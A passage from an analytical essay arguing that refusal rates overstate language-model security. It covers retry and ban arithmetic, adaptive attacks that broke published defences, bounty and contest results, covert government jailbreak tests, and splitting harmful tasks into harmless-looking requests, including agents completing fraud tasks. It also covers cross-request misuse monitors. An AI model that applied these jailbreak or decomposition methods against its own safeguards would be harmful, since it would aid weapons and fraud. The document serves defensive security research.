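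Some defences mainly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases a request several times and takes a majority vote, cut the success rate of single attempts from about 50% to 33% on two of the open models. But the share of requests that succeeded within 100 attempts fell by no more than four percentage points. A developer who measured only single attempts would report that the defence had removed a third of successful attacks, although it would barely hinder an attacker who kept trying.

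The study tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its comparison of measurement methods is more likely to carry over to larger models than its success rates. Many of the successes were also of limited use. Of the 67 requests that got past SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B with the fixed disguise, only 24 produced an answer with operationally useful details.

### One success or success every time

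Best-of-N counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. Monteuuis and colleagues, in *The Great Pretender* (2026), argue that a useful jailbreak should work consistently, and propose counting a success only if all k tries succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent text prompts that had already produced a harmful answer, the prompts worked again only about 30% of the time on average. A prompt that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten tries, but less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of working all ten times.

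The choice of measure also affects which model looks more secure. The next table shows both measures for the three imaginary models from the previous section, each of which refuses 98.5% of harmful requests when asked once.

| Model | At least one success in 10 tries | Success in all 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 14% | practically 0% |
| Mixed | 9% | 0.0002% |
| All-or-nothing | 1.5% | 1.5% |

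The uniform model is the weakest against an attacker who needs one success and the strongest against one who needs ten in a row. Its failures are spread thinly over all requests, so an attacker can retry any request until it works but is unlikely to make it work every time.

Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one good answer, which they can keep, so the right measure is whether any attempt succeeds. They must still recognise the good answer among the bad ones, which can be hard without expertise. Consistency matters more to someone who sells a jailbreak or builds an automated fraud service on a model. It also matters when an AI agent has to complete a long task and a refusal halfway would ruin the operation.

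Even these attackers can often retry when a single step fails. At a 30% success rate, an answer takes 3.3 tries on average, which makes a fraud service slower and more expensive to run but doesn't stop it. The all-tries measure therefore understates the risk from most attackers who can discard a refusal and ask again.

Attackers can also look for reliable prompts from the start. Monteuuis and colleagues compared prompts that had passed one check during the search with prompts that had passed ten in a row. When success later required ten harmful verdicts in a row, the prompts from the stricter search had a success rate 12 to 30 percentage points higher. The size of the gain is uncertain because the tests used a small set of requests and open models with limited safety training, and randomness in the judge caused part of the inconsistency. But the result fits the arithmetic, which shows that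 an attacker can make extra attempts early on to need fewer later.

### When failed attempts lead to a ban

The strongest objection to these experiments is that real attackers can't retry freely. Thousands of garbled versions of the same harmful request are easy to notice, and an operator who monitors for abuse can close the account long before the 10,000th attempt.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a permanent ban with probability q. Let S be the attacker's overall chance of succeeding before a ban. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails without a ban and the attacker is back where they started:

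S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p/(p + q − pq)

With p = 1.5%, S is 23% if q is 5%, as in the previous section, and 3% if q is 50%. The attacker makes 1/(p + q − pq) attempts on average, or about 16 and 2 respectively. If every failure leads to a ban, S equals p, and only in that case does a 98.5% refusal rate mean that this attacker fails 98.5% of the time.

These figures assume the same p for every request. If p varies around an average of 1.5%, the overall chance is lower because S is concave in p, like the curve for repeated attempts. Against the all-or-nothing model, the overall chance stays at 1.5% for any q. For independent attempts at a 5% ban risk, it is therefore at most 23%.

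Bans make best-of-N far less threatening than the success rates after 10,000 attempts suggest, but several things weaken them. One is that a banned attacker may open another account. If each new account gives a fresh and independent chance S, the total grows quickly:

| Chance of a ban per failed attempt | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
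| 100% | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |

A strict ban policy therefore protects best when new accounts are expensive or the operator can link them to the same person. Identity checks and payment requirements make accounts more expensive, so they affect security without changing the refusal rate.

Another weakness is that operators don't notice every failure. Banning people after one or two refusals would also punish researchers, novelists and anyone whose harmless question the model misunderstood, so operators have a reason to keep q low for ambiguous requests. An attacker benefits if their failures look ambiguous. Detection days later may also be too late to stop someone who needed only one answer.

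Finally, the reply doesn't apply to models that anyone can download. No operator sees the attempts, so q is zero and only time and hardware limit how many the attacker can make. *Depth, Not Breadth* generated 10,000 answers for every combination of attack and defence it tested, all on models its researchers ran themselves. For such a model, the success rate after thousands of attempts is a realistic measure of how well its refusals resist attack, and the only other protection is the limit of the model's capabilities.

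## Attackers who rephrase and learn

A best-of-N attacker makes a new random change to the same request on each attempt and learns nothing from earlier attempts. Most people who want something badly will instead read the refusal, work out what triggered it, and change that part of the request. An attacker who changes approach in response to the safeguards is called adaptive, and premise 4 of the argument assumes that no attacker is.

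### Random retries and search with feedback

Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a disguise for a harmful request has five features, such as its setting and its tone, with four options each, and only one of the 1,024 combinations gets past the safeguards. An attacker who picks combinations at random needs 1,024 attempts on average, and a random test of them would show a refusal rate of 99.9%. Now suppose the attacker can tell when changing one feature helps, perhaps because the refusal becomes less firm. They can then settle the features one at a time, with at most three changes to each after the first attempt, and succeed within 16 attempts.

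Real safeguards give vaguer feedback, and the features of a request interact, so the saving is usually smaller. The saving also varies between models. In Franco's attacks, tree search succeeded nearly three times as often as a single persuasive reframing against Claude Opus 4.8, but only slightly more often against Fable 5.1.

### The average technique and the best one

Adaptive attackers also make the average a poor summary. Let s(t) be the share of harmful requests in some domain on which a technique t succeeds. A test that uses many techniques equally often measures average-case robustness, while security against someone who can choose a technique depends on the worst case:

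average-case success = average of s(t) over the techniques in the test

worst-case success = largest s(t) over all techniques an attacker could use

Suppose a test uses 50 techniques, of which 49 never work and one works on 75% of requests. The average success rate is 1.5%, so the model's refusal rate is 98.5%. An attacker who doesn't know which technique works may have to try all 50, but anyone that attacker then tells can use it immediately and succeed on 75% of requests. The 98.5% refusal rate doesn't measure how well the model resists people who already know the technique.

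An attack technique can be useful to people who use other models. After a 2025 contest, Gray Swan reported that attacks designed for one model often worked on others.

Testers can't measure the worst case directly, because there are endless possible techniques. The best technique they have found gives only a lower limit on how bad the worst case is. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but when an attack fails, a different one might still work.

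### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Every attack repeated the same loop. It proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to the goal, kept the promising ones, and adjusted how it produced new ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. One used gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's output, and another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. The third was a genetic search in which a language model suggested mutations, and the fourth was an online contest with more than 500 people. For each defence,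 the researchers chose the automated method they thought most likely to work.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
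| StruQ | Trains the model against injected instructions | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | bypassed in every case |
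| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's original paper had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

Fixed tests are a poor guide partly because developers use known attacks to build their defences. The defences then do well against those attacks and similar ones, but an attacker has no reason to use only these. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Many of the attacks that beat the detectors were not obviously harmful, so the detectors couldn't have flagged them without also blocking much more harmless text.

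In the best-of-N experiments, retrying with random changes succeeded on 52% of HarmBench requests within 10,000 attempts against a model defended with Circuit Breakers. Reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% against the same defence in another group's tests. The comparison is rough because the two groups set up their tests separately, so learning may not account for the whole difference.

Knowing how the defence works also helps the attacker. The genetic search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time with information about how it works. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker has this knowledge, because secrets about a system's design tend to leak.

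The study is weaker evidence about refusals than about defences in general. Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target users who ask for something harmful, and the study tested the other ten against prompt injection. The researchers also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and they gave the search access to the detectors' confidence scores, which chatbot users normally can't see. They wanted to know whether attackers could break each defence at all, not how hard it would be. A 95% success rate in the study therefore doesn't mean that an attacker with a laptop and a free account would succeed 95% of the time.

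On a selection of scenarios, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100%. But this compares one program with hundreds of people, and a scenario counted as a success if any one contestant succeeded.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly research prototypes or small add-on filters. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a stronger case, because the company developed them for its own products and has paid people to attack them. They cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

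The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

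The two results give very different impressions of the same defence. A jailbreak picked at random from Anthropic's test has about a 1 in 23 chance of success, but someone who has the universal jailbreak can expect answers to most of their questions.

Further testing found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or get the model to disguise its answer, and classifiers that read the request and answer separately often missed the connection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also measured how much such disguises reduce the model's performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The gap between the attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that do less damage.

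The 2026 version checks each answer together with its request. A probe that uses little compute screens every exchange by examining the model's internal activity, and a stronger classifier helps judge the suspicious ones. Cunningham and colleagues developed this design in stages and had people attack the system at each stage, using eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

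| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Real user requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final version's result came from more than 1,700 hours of attacks. The final version blocks a smaller share of real requests than the separate classifiers did, so its improvement over them didn't come from refusing more.

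One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts means that 99.9995% of attempts failed to find one. An attacker who obtained the technique could reuse it until Anthropic closed the gap, so reading that percentage like a refusal rate could greatly overstate how many attempts the next attacker needs.

Whether the final version has a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues report none because no attack got answers to all eight questions. But they say the 2025 definition counts any strategy that works consistently on a majority of target questions in a domain. An attack that gets answers to at least six of the eight would seem to qualify.

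The counts are also too small to show how much safer the final version is. If it were no better than the separate classifiers, we would expect 198,000 attempts to find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none and about a 32% chance of finding no attack that answers all eight questions. These calculations treat discoveries as independent and equally likely on every attempt, which is a simplification because attackers learn as they go. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards during the programme. The final version is probably more robust, but the table alone doesn't establish that.

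The two-stage design is the clearest example of how an attack can exist even though no one in a contest finds it. No one in the bounty programme found an attack that got answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same design, although they needed automated tools and a lot of work.

### Attempts, people and models in Gray Swan's contests

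Public contests show more of what people can do when they adapt. NIST favours them because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor their methods to particular targets. Gray Swan runs such contests on its Arena platform and awards prizes.

The totals that Gray Swan publishes alongside its newest contest, Hazard Hunt, held from November 16 to 27, 2026, look very different depending on the unit:

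| Unit | Number | Share with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, counted as user messages | 5.7 million | 2.8% |
| Participants | 4,508 | 26% |
| Models in the contest's ranking | 24 | 100% |

The 26% is 1,179 people. The 100% follows from the ranking, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded against even the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% succeeded against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

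These totals are separate from Gray Swan's all-time figures, which cover 19 contests since September 2024, 147 models and 8.5 million conversations. The totals include 26 tested models, two more than the ranking, so the totals and the ranking may not cover exactly the same models.

A developer could truthfully report that 97.2% of attempts failed, and a critic that every ranked model failed. The share of people who succeed is more useful for judging security against determined attackers than the share of attempts that succeed, because it accounts for persistence and learning. But it also depends on how long people kept trying. The 74% who never succeeded include anyone who signed up and gave up after three messages.

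Success was also very uneven. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If everyone had sent that many, and each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once. Instead, about three quarters of participants never succeeded, while the rest averaged 133 successes each. Differences in effort must explain some of this, but skill and reusable techniques probably explain much of it.

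Counting each message as an attempt also lowers the measured success rate of attacks that take several turns. If an attacker needs ten messages to lead a model into a harmful answer, the one successful conversation counts as one success in ten attempts.

Success rates per attempt are equally unreliable as a measure of progress. In a contest run with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes those attempts as prompt injections against AI agents. The 2.8% in the November 2026 contest is only slightly lower, but the models, tasks and contestants had all changed, so the small difference doesn't show that models hardly improved. If models and attackers improve at the same pace, the rate can stay the same while an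 unskilled attacker's chances fall sharply.

A smaller contest had a similar outcome. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models in its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and that every model failed at least once.

Attacks from the contests also feed Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker. For three models released in November 2026, it gives these chances that one attempt gets past the safeguards:

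| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% on chemical weapons is close to the 1.5% failure rate in the running example, but the test is much harder because it consists of jailbreaks. Even so, the 1.4% is an average over attacks that people devised earlier. An attacker who works on Astra itself can drop attacks that fail and develop those that nearly succeed, so the figure is probably a better guide to someone's first attempt than to their hundredth.

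### Covert tests by the Government Accountability Office

Contestants know they are in a contest, and Gray Swan's contests hide the models' names. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, instead covertly tested ordinary chatbots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, describes four tests, one each on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two tests used a scenario about an explosive attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two used one about an attack on the electrical grid.

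All four chatbots' safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators then got around them with common techniques, and each chatbot produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information was viable.

The order of events matters most for premise 4. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, states that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only after they improvised in response to each chatbot's answers. A test containing only those prewritten prompts would have given all four chatbots a perfect score.

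Brinsa also reports that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy. By that count, 99.1% of the responses were acceptable, yet GAO obtained information that it considered viable for an attack. Both findings can be true, because a few answers can supply most of what an attacker lacks. OpenAI and GAO may also have judged the same answers differently.

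Four tests are a small sample. If they were independent, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Each chatbot was tested in only one scenario, so the results can't be used to rank them. The companies have also released newer models since the spring.

GAO's definition of success also didn't require a completed attack. The investigators didn't carry out the plans, and GAO states that the information wasn't new. The chatbots added speed by assembling in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months. The tests are therefore good evidence that an initial refusal didn't stop a persistent user, but weaker evidence about how much danger the answers added.

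### How typical the contestants are

One objection to this evidence is that contests attract people who are unusually good at breaking models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that fewer people are now able and willing to do this. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said this is because models have become much more robust since 2024 and attacks on AI agents require more technical skill. In Gray Swan's first contest, some models failed within minutes, and skilled contestants could usually break even the best-protected ones within about a day.

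The objection is right about casual users. About three quarters of the people who chose to enter the November contest never succeeded, and a random member of the public would probably do worse. The 26% of entrants who succeeded is therefore not a good estimate of the share of all would-be criminals who can break a model.

The objection is less convincing for determined attackers, who by definition have some skill and keep trying. Skill is also easier to acquire than the objection suggests. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. By Brinsa's account, GAO's investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, although they may have been more skilled than the people they played. Unskilled people can also reuse techniques that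 skilled attackers developed.

Contests can also miss the most capable attackers. Someone who could sell a universal jailbreak, or wants to use it, has a reason not to reveal it for a prize. The difference in ability can be large. Experts broke Anthropic's two-stage classifier after the bounty participants had failed to.

Some models do withstand capable testers. The research organisation FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up in its tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed at a cost of under $300.

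### Defenders also learn

Developers can respond to what attackers find, so a count of past jailbreaks can overstate the current danger. After attackers exploited the fact that Anthropic's classifiers read requests and answers separately, Anthropic redesigned them to read both together. This cut the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt by more than half.

Developers can fix a problem quickly when a friendly tester reports it. SecureBio reported the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra on October 30, 2026, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later, before the model's public release.

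The benefit depends on how fast developers fix jailbreaks compared with how fast attackers find new ones. Suppose attackers need 60 days to find a new universal jailbreak after the last one stops working, and the developer needs 5 days to notice and fix it. A working jailbreak then exists for 5 days out of every 65, or about 8% of the time. If the developer needs 60 days instead, one exists half the time. An attacker with a prepared list of questions can wait for a working jailbreak and ask them all at once. The developer can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, so one that attackers keep private may last much longer than one reported through a bounty programme.

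A fix can also be too narrow. Nasr and colleagues found that training a model on a fixed collection of past attacks gave little protection against new ones. Anthropic's change was more promising because it removed a weakness that many attacks shared, instead of training the classifiers to recognise particular attacks.

Because both sides keep changing, any measured rate applies to a particular date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly tests a range of models on the same 542 biology prompts. Between October 6 and November 5, 2026, most models' results barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This helps legitimate users, and it shows that a model's behaviour can change substantially after the developer publishes its refusal rate.

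## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

Some attackers split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combine the answers themselves. Researchers call this decomposition. Unlike rephrasing, it doesn't require getting a harmful request past the safeguards. The argument excludes decomposition through premise 5, the assumption that the harm needs one answer to a recognisably harmful request.

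A model that refuses every recognisably harmful request can still help someone complete a harmful task if no single request reveals the task. Suppose a tutor refuses 100% of requests to write students' essays. A student can instead ask the tutor to suggest a thesis, recommend sources, outline the argument, show what a good opening looks like and correct a draft. Each request is ordinary tutoring, but the finished essay is mostly the tutor's work.

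### From requests to tasks

A refusal rate counts requests, while harm comes from completed tasks. Suppose a task has n parts, the attacker needs all of them, and the model answers each part with probability a. If the answers are independent:

chance of getting every part = aⁿ

If a harmful task is split into eight requests and the model answers each one 98% of the time, the attacker gets all eight answers 85% of the time, assuming refusals are independent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 84%, if no task gets more than one refusal, to 98%, if the refusals all fall on the same tasks. With independent refusals and one retry for each refused request at the same odds, the attacker gets all eight answers 99.7% of the time.

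To reduce the attacker's chance of success to 1.5%, the model would have to refuse 41% of these harmless-looking requests, or 64% if the attacker gets two tries at each. Ordinary users send the same requests, so they would also lose much of the model's help.

By the same formula, a model can also be more secure than its refusal rate suggests. If all eight parts are recognisably harmful and the model answers each 1.5% of the time, an attacker with one try at each has practically no chance of getting all eight. A refusal rate can therefore overstate or understate a model's security, depending on how recognisably harmful the parts are.

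### A guarded model and an unguarded one

Some tasks have a part that looks harmful however it is worded. An attacker can send that part to a different model, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Their attacker uses a frontier model, which is highly capable but refuses harmful requests, and a weak model, which rarely refuses but usually can't do the whole task well. The attacker gives the hard, harmless parts to the frontier model and the easy, harmful ones to the weak model.

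The researchers tested four tasks: writing code with a deliberate security flaw, writing hacking scripts, making explicit images, and writing tweets to turn simulated readers against a politician. They split the tasks by hand for the flawed code and the images, and had the weak model do it for the other two. They also tested models alone, usually both by making a single request and by splitting the task but giving every part to the same model. For a model alone, the table shows the better of the two results.

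| Task | Frontier model alone | Weak model alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code (Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B) | 0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code (Claude 3 Opus, Mistral 7B) | 0% | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts (Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral 8x7B) | 1.5% | 10.8% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unusual settings (DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |

Claude 3 Opus refused nearly all the harmful coding requests, but adding it to Llama 2 70B still raised the success rate at producing flawed code by about 39 percentage points. Nobody jailbroke Opus, and it did only the harmless parts of the work, so better refusal training wouldn't have helped.

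The rates are rough. GPT-4 judged the code and the scripts, Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, and all the models are now old. But GPT-4's errors would have to differ greatly between the two conditions to produce a jump from 3% to 43%.

### Information leaked across several answers

An attack success rate depends on whether a single answer was harmful, so it can count every answer in a split task as safe. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measured how much the attacker had learned by the end. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. The attacker's own model gives the correct answer a probability p₀ before it questions the guarded model and p₁ afterwards. They define "impermissible information leakage" as:

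leakage = p₁ × log(p₁/p₀)

The logarithm measures how many times larger the probability became, and multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to attackers who end up confident. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first gives a leakage of 1.98 and the second 0.02.

The researchers compared splitting with PAIR, a jailbreak that keeps rewriting a request until it works. The model they attacked had filters on both requests and answers. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting leaked 0.95 on average on the biology questions and PAIR leaked 0.43. Splitting also set off the filters less often, 0.34 times per attack versus 1.15 for PAIR. On the chemistry questions, splitting's advantage with the same attacker was small enough to be due to chance.

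Glukhov and colleagues then asked what it would take to prevent leakage. If a safeguard limits the expected leakage from any one answer to ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Where that term is zero, a developer who wants to keep the total below some limit can divide the limit by k and apply the result to each answer. One safeguard that does this gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing useful:

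t = ε ÷ (largest expected leakage from one unprotected answer), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose one unprotected answer could leak up to 0.5, and the developer wants ten answers together to leak no more than 0.5. Each may then leak only 0.05, so t is 10% and the safeguard withholds nine answers in ten. The model's usefulness provably falls to the same 10% on every request the safeguard covers, including requests from honest users.

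They also proved that under any safeguard that keeps leakage below ε, an honest user can learn at most ε plus two terms from an answer. One term grows as the user's question moves away from the harmful ones, and the other grows as the answer makes an attacker more confident of something harmless. The limit therefore mainly affects people whose legitimate questions are close to dangerous ones, such as vaccine researchers. To apply the theorem exactly, a developer would have to know what attackers already believe and what they want to find out, so it is more useful as a warning about the trade-off between preventing leakage and informing honest users than as a design for a safeguard.

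### Split tasks on newer models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 50 biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models usually get wrong. Each attack was allowed 12 calls to the guarded model per question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly with the best of four jailbreaks and with the better of two ways of splitting each question.

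| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting beat jailbreaks by the widest margin on GPT-5, which refused almost all direct requests. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, so the attacker often succeeded with some of them missing. The aⁿ formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success in cases like this, where a few good hints are enough to find the answer.

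The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates what GPT-5 contributed, because a refusal scores zero while a guess on a multiple-choice question is sometimes right. The weak model's score on its own, which was close to random guessing, is the fairer baseline.

Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from completing a harmful task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether AI agents would carry out 253 harmful office-computing tasks, such as financial crime and tampering with records, in a simulated workplace. GPT-4o split the tasks into an average of six parts each. The agents received the parts one at a time with no memory of earlier ones, as if each part came from a different account. A task counted as refused if the agent declined any part, and as completed only if the outcome passed every check.

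| Result for six of the seven agents | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
| Fully completed | at most 2.8% | 42.7% to 68.3% |

If refusals were independent, the six agents, which include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused about 1% to 3% of the individual parts, close to the 2% in the eight-part example. The seventh agent, a small open-weight model, refused only 23.8% of the whole tasks to begin with.

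For each of the seven agents, most of the incomplete split tasks (67.9% to 97.2%) involved no refusal; the agent tried and made a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. Such mistakes are poor protection, since a later model may make fewer of them.

Tests on fraud had similar results. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), models helped more when the parts of a task were framed as benign rather than openly malicious. With the benign framing, Claude Sonnet 4's score for how actionable its help was rose from 1.25 to 2.03. The study's system-level jailbreaks had no clear effect.

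### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers have used decomposition outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected and stopped. According to Anthropic's account, as summarised by the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work on its own. Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers breached a small number of the targets.

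The attackers' software divided the operation into small tasks that looked like routine defensive work. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later recognised the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. The attackers also posed as a cybersecurity firm testing its defences, so splitting alone doesn't explain their success. But a refusal test of plain requests to break into a company probably wouldn't have tested for either tactic.

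### Skill and the availability of the parts

Splitting a task and reassembling the answers takes expertise for some tasks, but software can now do much of this work for computing tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to do all the splitting. In the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises with a standard setup. When it directed several copies of GPT-5.2, each given only its own part, it solved 36.7% to 40.0% of them.

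These exercises have a clear end point, so the attacker's software can check whether it has succeeded. Someone trying to make a physical weapon has no such check, so they have to judge whether the answers fit together and work out which one is wrong when something fails. The need for expertise is therefore better protection against physical weapons than against computer intrusions.

The parts may also be available elsewhere, in textbooks or from models without safeguards, in which case a guarded model adds little by supplying them. There is some evidence for this. Mistral 7B wrote working but flawed code about a quarter of the time without help. When Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built their question set, only about 1% of the 4,800 candidates passed every filter, and the last filter removed most of the questions that reached it because weak models answered them correctly too often.

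The guarded model matters more on harder tasks. As a check, Kothamasu and colleagues gave their 253 whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It didn't refuse any of the tasks, but it also failed to complete any. Attackers can download much stronger models, including GLM-5.3, one of the seven agents in the study, so the advantage of using a guarded model may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

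### Monitoring across requests

Developers can monitor a series of requests instead of judging each one alone, just as a tutor who gets all five essay questions from one student in one afternoon may well work out what the student is doing. How well monitoring works depends on which requests the monitor can link together.

Monitors do best within a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor setups on simulated agent transcripts. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks. AUC is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

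Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. All the monitors did poorly on this for split tasks. An alarm raised after the goal is complete may help investigators, but it comes too late to prevent harm such as data theft.

The 2025 study by Brown and colleagues found that tracking a user's prompts across separate conversations improves detection. A standard classifier that judged prompts one at a time had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. The researchers kept a list of each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30, and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms still rose sharply when attackers hid their requests among many harmless ones.

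Attackers can also spread a task over several accounts. The monitor from the 2026 study groups similar requests from different accounts and passes suspicious groups to a language model. In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of split attacks while blocking something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% with a similar effect on harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, each affecting 1.47% of harmless conversations.

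Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks. If a service interrupted 1.47% of its harmless conversations, it would interrupt 14,700 out of every million. Brown and colleagues conclude that their monitor helps catch such attacks but doesn't solve the problem.

### When nobody can link the requests

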